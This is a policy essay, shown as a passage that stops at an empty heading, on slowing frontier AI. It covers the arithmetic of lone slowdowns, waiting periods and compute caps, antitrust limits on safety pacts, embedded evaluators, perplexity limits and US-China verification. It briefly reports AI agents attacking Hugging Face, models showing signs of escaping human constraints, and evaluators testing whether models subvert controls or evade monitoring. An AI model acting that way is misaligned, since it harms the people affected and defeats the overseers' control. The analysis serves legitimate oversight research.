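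A law can both protect a company and slow it down, so legislators do not have to settle the company's motives to decide whether the law is good. They can learn more about those motives during the negotiations. If Congress drops the waiting period and the pacing thresholds but keeps the audits, Anthropic will have to decide whether to fight for the parts that would slow its own work.

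## Models of how much time a lone slowdown buys

A waiting period or a postponed training run is useful only if it delays dangerous AI. The size of its lead limits how long a developer can do this alone, because once a rival catches up, the rival decides how fast the frontier moves.

### Spending a lead

In a made-up example of this limit, a company called Alder is six months ahead of another, Cedar, and both normally progress at the same speed. Alder then drops to half speed while Cedar keeps going. Each month Alder makes half a month's progress and Cedar makes a full month's, so the lead is gone after twelve months. Alder has made six months of progress in that year, so it has delayed its own work by six months.

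Alder would gain the same six months at any other reduced speed. If it stopped completely, Cedar would catch up in six months. If it slowed by only 10 per cent, its lead would last five years, and it would lose a tenth of that time, which is also six months. If Alder stays slow after Cedar passes it, it delays only itself. By the same reasoning, a second-place company that slows down alone does not delay the frontier unless the leader slows down in response.

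The sum changes if the follower depends on the leader, for example by copying its methods or training on its models' outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose Cedar loses a third of whatever speed Alder gives up. When Alder drops to half speed, Cedar slows to five-sixths. The gap now closes by only a third of a month each month, so the lead lasts 18 months and Alder delays its work by nine. In general,

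delay = lead / (1 − share)

where the share is the fraction of the leader's lost speed that the follower loses too. The leader's own speed drops out because slowing more gains more delay each month but uses up the lead sooner. The share matters a great deal. At one half, the delay is twice the lead, and at nine-tenths it is ten times the lead.

This formula assumes that both companies would otherwise move along the same path at the same speed, that the share stays constant, that Cedar does not change its plans in response, and that Alder will use up its whole lead. Recursive self-improvement does not by itself invalidate the formula, since a lead counted in months stays the same if both companies accelerate along the same path. But each month of lead then represents a bigger difference in capability, so a leader may be less willing to give it up.

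### How long the leads are

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), American frontier developers are even closer together than the few months Amodei mentions, with the leader's two strongest competitors beginning 2027 one month behind. With a one-month lead and a share of one third, a company acting alone could delay the frontier by about six weeks.

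The American lead over China is longer, but estimates of it vary. Amodei says in his November essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym, that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that, regardless of country of origin, the best freely downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

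By other measures, the race looks almost level. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. This percentage has to be converted into time before it can be used in the formula. If the best models gained 0.9 per cent a month on the same scale, the gap would be three months; at 0.3 per cent a month, it would be nine.

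Comparisons also depend on which tests and models are chosen. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the model's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests that China is ahead, while the one with Fable 5 suggests that it is behind. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

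*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. But it estimates that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. In the formula, a year's delay from a six-month lead implies a share of one half. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by themselves only up to the length of their lead amounts to assuming a share of zero.

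If China could steal the models, even a long lead might disappear overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason and wants developers to use a slowdown to improve their security. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead by the time AI exceeds human abilities. The formula leaves out this possibility because in it a slowdown can only shorten the lead.

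Parrack also questions the assumption that leader and follower can do research equally fast. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then slow to roughly 53 per cent of its full speed and still keep its lead. So far, the extra chips have not produced a steadily growing lead. The AI Futures Project's estimated range of the lead for August 2026 is centred slightly below Epoch AI's average since 2023. Copying may have let Chinese developers keep up despite fewer chips. Parrack's argument is mainly about the future, when AI does more of the research.

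### What the proposed delays would achieve

The best available estimates for Anthropic's measures come from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, which includes recursive self-improvement. In December 2026, Lifland used it to estimate the effects of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, its 14-day waiting period, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law.

The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods cause longer delays. The table also includes estimates for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

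| Wait before a new model can be used in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland describes his figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. They also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. A rule that covered only large improvements would probably achieve less. Gould and Bostock's results agree fairly well with Lifland's but do not independently confirm them, because both rely on the same forecasting model.

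The wait delays later milestones more because the losses build up. Researchers who always work with a slightly older model take longer to build the next one, and their successors start from further behind. But Gould and Bostock point out that the researchers never have to stop, because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

A single postponed training run matters even less, for much the same reason. Suppose the postponed model would have made Alder's researchers 6 per cent faster, a figure chosen to match Lifland's result. If they go without it for 42 days, they lose 6 per cent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. Meanwhile they keep testing ideas, improving data and further training existing models. When the postponed run starts, it benefits from what they learned during the delay.

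Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this store of unused improvements an overhang. They were writing about OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits, but the problem is the same. If the limits were lifted or a company broke them, it could use the stored improvements immediately and make up much of the delayed progress. A thief could use them too. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They still support the limits, since a delay can be worthwhile even if faster progress follows.

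Waiting periods create an overhang as well, because a developer builds up models that it is not yet allowed to use for research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting training continue during the wait and blocking only internal uses of the model other than safety testing. The wait for each version of the model would start when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of that version. If the wait also blocked training, the developer would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

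Limiting computing power would have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the percentage of its computing power that each company can use to improve capabilities. In their example, a company starts at 64 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, when automated research makes AI improve very rapidly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows progress immediately and the wait has longer-term benefits.

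All these figures depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* notes that a rule against using the newest models for research has larger effects if progress would otherwise be very fast. A sceptic about recursive self-improvement could therefore accept the rule, expecting to lose little by it. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that software improvements alone will not set off runaway progress. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of that length. In such a model, progress depends on chips for training and experiments, so keeping new models away from researchers would have little effect. A company that kept adding chips at the same rate would hardly slow down.

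Estimates of a developer's own delay also have to be compared with its lead. If Alder is one month ahead of Cedar and adopts a 60-day wait alone, Cedar will pass it before the wait ends. With a 14-day wait, Alder could stay ahead. This may be a sensible reason for Anthropic to try the short wait by itself and ask for a law to impose the long one.

### A year or many years

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's waiting period would not add the "year or two" that he says could greatly reduce the risk. He also proposes capability thresholds, which could add much more time, but nobody can estimate how much until he says where he would set them. Larsen and Dean's cap would add about a year, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over.

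Lifland expects alignment work to take many years. Even if AI speeds it up, he does not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. In July the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Any American lead is far too short to allow a delay of that length.

Both sides think a year would help, but they disagree about how much risk would remain. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, gives a purely illustrative example in which going at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk that AI irreversibly takes over, and careful American regulation reduces it to around 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead of China. That would be a great reduction, but it would still leave an appalling risk. For someone who put the initial risk at 10 per cent, the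 same proportional cut would leave about 5 per cent.

Amodei writes in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which is more ambitious than greatly reducing them. He must therefore either assume a much lower starting risk than the AI Futures Project's example does or expect more from each year of research. Today's models may give researchers plenty of failures to study, but that does not show how soon anyone will learn to prevent such failures in much more capable models.

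The timing of a slowdown also matters, because a leader can use up its lead only once. Delaying for a year now would let researchers study today's models for longer, while delaying later would give them more capable AI to help with the work. *How to pace the US frontier* values later time more highly, and criticises a constant cap on computing power because most of the time it adds comes at lower capability levels. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start sooner. A country that waits may change its mind, fail to recognise the moment, or find that someone has already stolen its lead.

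A developer can also reduce the risk without gaining any time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and improving capabilities. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Capabilities still arrive on the same dates. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point under the best rule Gan tested.

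Gan's model assumes both starting risks and the rate at which computing power produces useful safety knowledge. If safety research mainly needs time for people to think and argue, extra chips will achieve less. But the result weakens one excuse for inaction, because a company that can't slow down for fear of losing its lead could still give more of its chips to safety research, even if that reduced sales. The lost revenue could eventually make it lose the lead too.

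### Acting out the race

Researchers have tried to find out whether a leading developer would use its lead to slow down, which arithmetic cannot predict, by asking people to act out the decision. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have been developing since 2019, players take the roles of government leaders and company executives as AI advances. Its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes their finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". In the games, firms stressed safety when they dealt with governments but often gave it a low priority internally.

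"Generally" allows for games in which somebody slowed down, and it gives no rate. The finding about safety sounds a lot like Birch. But players who already believe that technology companies behave this way may do the same when told to run one, so the result could reflect the industry's reputation as much as its incentives.

The scenario chosen for a tabletop exercise can largely determine its result. In one exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the US executive was much more competent and worried about AI than the organisers expected in reality, and led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. That exercise could show players what problems such an agreement might face, but not how likely an agreement was.

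RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. They face an AI crisis, discuss the options their staff present and advise the president on how to respond. RAND's report on one scenario covers four runs. Such exercises are good for finding options that officials overlook under pressure, but less useful for judging a company's promise to slow down, because the players are advising a government in an emergency.

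Even 43 games cannot be used to estimate real-world odds, because the players are not a random sample of executives, the designers choose the rewards and the available moves, and nobody loses a real company by slowing down. Games are better for comparing conditions. Facilitators could randomly choose the sessions in which a rival visibly slows down, then compare how often the other companies slow down in the two kinds of session.

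## Whether rival companies can agree and check each other

The American frontier developers are so closely matched that none can hold back the frontier for long alone. A longer slowdown needs several of them to agree, and each needs to know whether the others are keeping their word. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) quoted this offer in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and warned that Anthropic's own lawyers might have good reason to advise against it.

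### Why a safety pact may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, "per se", which means without considering the reasons for them. If Alder and Cedar promise each other not to develop or release better models for six months, a court could see this as two sellers jointly withholding a product from their customers.

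Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court rejected that argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and would owe three times the damage if it lost. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

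The Act covers agreements, so Alder may slow down alone, and Cedar may decide for itself to follow. But even a public offer carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude, because its chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which it would stop fighting for market share. Valassis settled. An offer to slow down for safety differs from an offer about prices, but "we will slow if they do" also makes one company's conduct depend on its rival's.

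| Arrangement | Legal risk in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company slows alone and explains why | Low | There is no agreement |
| Companies share findings about dangerous behaviour or test each other's models | Usually low | They can do this without limiting what anyone sells |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Medium | One company's failed test holds back another's products |
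| Companies sign a pact to stop training or releasing models | High | A court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Companies obey a law that makes them stop | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The two middle arrangements come from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and developers of similar models then pause too. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make such a scheme effective and would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

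Joint safety research carries less antitrust risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from trying them. Some precedents are reassuring. The two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. The risk grows when competitors discuss prices, release dates or future training runs, but partners in a slowdown most need to know about each other's future training runs.

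### The waiver and the view from Europe

In September, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating legal risk. Constantin reports that he asked governments only to permit the discussions, not to take part. The waiver would help companies negotiate limits, but they would need further protection to sign them. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, states and private plaintiffs still could.

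Congress could solve the whole problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause.

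American permission would not exempt AI companies from EU competition law, which covers foreign companies whose agreements affect the European market. The EU treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas an AI pact would be meant to protect the public. But the case shows that regulators will punish competitors for jointly slowing a technology even if the companies never discuss prices.

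The EU allows some agreements that restrict competition if they benefit consumers enough. Companies could once ask the Commission to approve an agreement in advance, but the EU abolished that option in 2004, so they must now judge for themselves whether they qualify and defend that judgement if challenged. Constantin notes that the Commission's soft safe harbour for sustainability standards does not cover AI safety. Developers would also have to argue that a slowdown meets the treaty's condition of promoting technical or economic progress, which they could do by saying that safer models are better products.

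The legal obstacle is therefore serious for a binding pact but minor for most other cooperation. Hanley and Rao distrust the request for an exemption as much as Sacks does, but they suggest how companies could structure safety talks in the meantime. Felstead takes the legal risk much more seriously, but he also opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow mechanism that they could not use as cover for ordinary collusion.

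A company could find out more by describing a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which has an existing procedure for saying whether it would challenge one. A refusal to rule out a challenge would support Amodei's claim that companies need government help. The request would be informative whatever the answer, because the companies would have to write down what they wanted to limit.

### What embedded evaluators see

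In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access about a month after promising it. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything that matters to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows outsiders the evidence and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

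Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can make them remove certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that this material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

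METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement was mild, but it concerned automated AI research, the capability that worries Amodei most.

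*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) predicted that METR would be no check at all. It argued that METR had too few staff, too many friends in the industry and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR's November review slightly weakens the charge that it is too friendly, but it does not affect the point about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators and a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

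### Did OpenAI follow?

On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman called giving evaluators employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do it too. About nine weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally.

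OpenAI does give outsiders access, but it defines what that access covers for each assessment. It can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, as well as conversations with the people responsible.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
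- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, in a six-week visit described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings too.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of partners. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

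The publication rules also limit what Apollo can report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. So if an employee mentions a hidden training run, Apollo has reason to investigate but cannot yet publish the claim.

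Anthropic's move was probably part of the reason OpenAI acted. Altman promised the same thing within hours, which is hard to explain otherwise. But the agreements came after the accord had committed both companies to outside auditors or evaluators, and both had already given an outside evaluator access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" included no promise of evaluators.

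OpenAI's promise was easy to compare with Anthropic's, yet what OpenAI delivered was narrower than what it had promised. Slowing down is a much greater sacrifice, so a company that hopes its rival will match a slowdown should expect the rival to fall further short.

### What they could catch, and what they could miss

Evaluators with broad access could check whether a developer is keeping most of its promises to hold back. They could look at job schedules to see whether a postponed training run had started, and at access records to see who had used a new model during a waiting period. A developer could hide a large run from them only if many employees kept silent.

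Small violations are harder to find. Suppose evaluators examine a random 5 per cent of the jobs on a company's chips. They have a 5 per cent chance of catching a violation that needs one job, and a 92 per cent chance of catching one that needs 50. These chances fall sharply if the company chooses which jobs they see. METR's assessment at OpenAI focuses on a single run, so even an excellent assessment could provide no information about a second run elsewhere.

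Rivals also need to hear the results in time. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that a pact may depend on how quickly the parties learn of a violation, and a report that appears weeks later, without most of its evidence, informs them late and only in part. The redactions remove material that would help a competitor, but a competitor would probably need some of that material to be reassured.

An evaluator that works inside both companies could avoid this conflict by telling each only whether the other had kept its promise. METR now has people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it is well placed to do this. METR would then resemble the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with the legal risk Felstead describes.

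### Four things to limit

Companies that could lawfully agree, and could check each other, would still have to choose what to restrict.

| What the agreement limits | What a checker has to establish | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for AI research | Which chips are doing which work | Describe capability research as safety work, or find more efficient methods |
| Capabilities, until a safety case shows that safeguards are adequate | Whether the argument is sound | Choose a lenient examiner |
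| Use of a new model to build the next one, for a waiting period | When the model was ready and who used it | Divide one large improvement into many small ones |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts a given text | Improve the model by other means |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It addresses the danger most directly but is the hardest to check, which is a large part of why Lifland prefers to cap computing power. But a cap becomes looser as researchers learn to do more with each chip. A waiting period is also fairly simple to check.

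### Pachocki's case for perplexity

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the next four words that actually appear. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the four words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

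Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on a set of its own unpublished code has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1.

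*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the many later techniques mainly harness that intelligence. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict the source of progress. It would also account for efficiency improvements, which a limit on computing power misses. A METR employee raised this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

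Under Pachocki's plan, developers would promise not to pass a common limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki also wants companies to check each other's safety claims but, like Altman and Brockman, has not set a first limit. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, so his essay put the company at some disadvantage, unlike most statements about pacing.

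### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures and considered loss an excellent research tool, but he had three objections to basing a limit on it.

Loss leaves out everything that a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published figures with Anthropic's index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results:

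| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

An inspector who measured only loss would find GPT-4o, o1 and o3 almost identical, although o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models and would reach a loss-based limit first, but o1 and o3 are both more capable.

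Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its score by changing how it trains or tests its models. Differences in measurement can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose Alder's model reads text in pieces of four characters, with a loss of 1.2 per piece, while Cedar's reads pieces of three characters, with a loss of 1.0. Per character, Alder's loss is 0.30 and Cedar's is 0.33, so Alder's model predicts better despite its higher loss per piece. Each company also tests on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the loss curves fall. Embedded evaluators could fix much of this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per character.

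Kaplan's third objection is harder to address. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining beyond a limit, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by pausing reinforcement learning, which makes the worry plausible.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best overall. If that held at the frontier, a year under a cap would yield roughly six months of progress (four to nine, given the statistical uncertainty). Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies could improve only later training. More effort there would make the cap less effective.

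Kaplan would track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI now disagree about what to measure, which is more specific than agreeing that somebody should slow down. Experiments could narrow this disagreement if both companies let the same evaluators test their models.

### If one company stays out

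How many companies must join depends on how long they want to slow down. Suppose Alder leads, Cedar is one month behind, a third company is two months behind and a fourth is four months behind. If the first three all delay by three months, the fourth ends up one month behind Alder, and the frontier is delayed by the full three months. A six-month delay would need the fourth company too.

If Cedar stays out of the three-month pact, it catches up with Alder after one month, then advances the frontier without the others and leads Alder by two months when the pact ends. If half of Cedar's progress depended on copying Alder's methods and outputs, it would take two months to catch up, but the pact would still fail before its end. If the leader had two competitors one month behind it, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a pact that left out either of them would delay the frontier by little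 more than a month.

If one company stayed out of the agreement, some of the members' customers and researchers would probably move to it, so it could speed up while the rest slowed down. The members could add a clause that releases them all if an outsider comes within a few weeks of the frontier. That would protect them and make joining less frightening, but it would also let the least willing developer near the frontier end the slowdown. Punishing the outsider would be legally risky, because competitors who jointly refuse to do business with a company may be organising an illegal boycott.

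A law would also bind a company that stayed out of a pact. Without a law, each company could adopt the same limits separately, which is how Kaplan understands Pachocki's proposal. This would carry less antitrust risk than a pact, provided the companies did decide separately. But any of them could then drop the limits without breaking a promise to the others. According to Stanciuc, Altman said at the Dreamforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. If OpenAI follows that principle, it should keep to its limits even when a competitor refuses to adopt them.

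## Whether the United States and China can agree and verify

A law binding every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Many people who would slow down only if everyone joined believe that China would refuse, or that nobody could check whether it was keeping a promise. Better inspections will not persuade an unwilling government, but if China is willing and only hard to check, engineers can start working on ways to verify compliance before any talks begin.

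### What Chinese officials say about the danger

Chinese authorities wrote about the risk of losing control of AI before the American chief executives asked for a slower pace. In September 2025 a national standards committee made preventing loss of control one of the principles of its AI safety framework. The next month the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to support AI research and to call for risk monitoring and safety supervision. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with regulators, whereas the American government's review of new models is voluntary.

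The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 prompted a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 钟言 (2026) asked who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, and argued that leading companies should develop AI prudently and add guardrails, but should not refuse to develop it. 钟言 also treated the attack as proof that American policy pays too little attention to safety.

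In November the journal itself published a starker warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. 青原 added that no country could contain such risks alone.

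青原 complains in the essay that technology keeps advancing faster than governance. A government can fix this by slowing the technology or by speeding up the governance. Amodei wants to slow the technology, while 青原 does not ask anyone to slow down and instead wants better tools for finding risks, faster emergency responses and firm safety limits, with reasonable room for industry to experiment. The essay also defends each country's right to choose how it regulates AI, which would make a uniform international limit on the speed of AI development harder to negotiate.

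*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

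China also gives up little by issuing a warning, and this one comes with complaints about American export controls. However, *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, so foreign publicity does not fully explain why it printed the warning. The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly, but weak evidence that they would accept limits on Chinese companies.

Chinese reactions to the American calls for a slowdown have included some suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted, as sceptics elsewhere did, that Anthropic's June appeal came soon after its share filing. In September the state-run *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The report shows that the warnings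 had reached the Chinese public, but it appeared two days before Amodei's essay and so does not show how Beijing viewed his plan.

### What Chinese developers do

Chinese developers are racing too. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) says that Alibaba publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence in 2025. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These ambitions don't prove that the companies would reject a joint slowdown, just as Anthropic's training runs prove little about whether Anthropic would.

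jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in AI far beyond it. If so, they probably expect a smaller catastrophe from racing than Amodei does. In the game with Alder and Cedar, a smaller disaster penalty can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, so a Chinese company might race even if it trusted every American promise.

Chinese developers' practice of publishing model weights makes a slowdown harder to enforce. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) reports that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let anyone download the weights of their leading models, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could restrict who used its earlier Mythos model, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or enforce a waiting period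 before others use them in AI research.

Publishing model weights has one advantage for a treaty. American officials can download a Chinese model and test it as thoroughly as they like, but Chinese officials can't test Claude or GPT this way because they don't have the weights.

### The September visit

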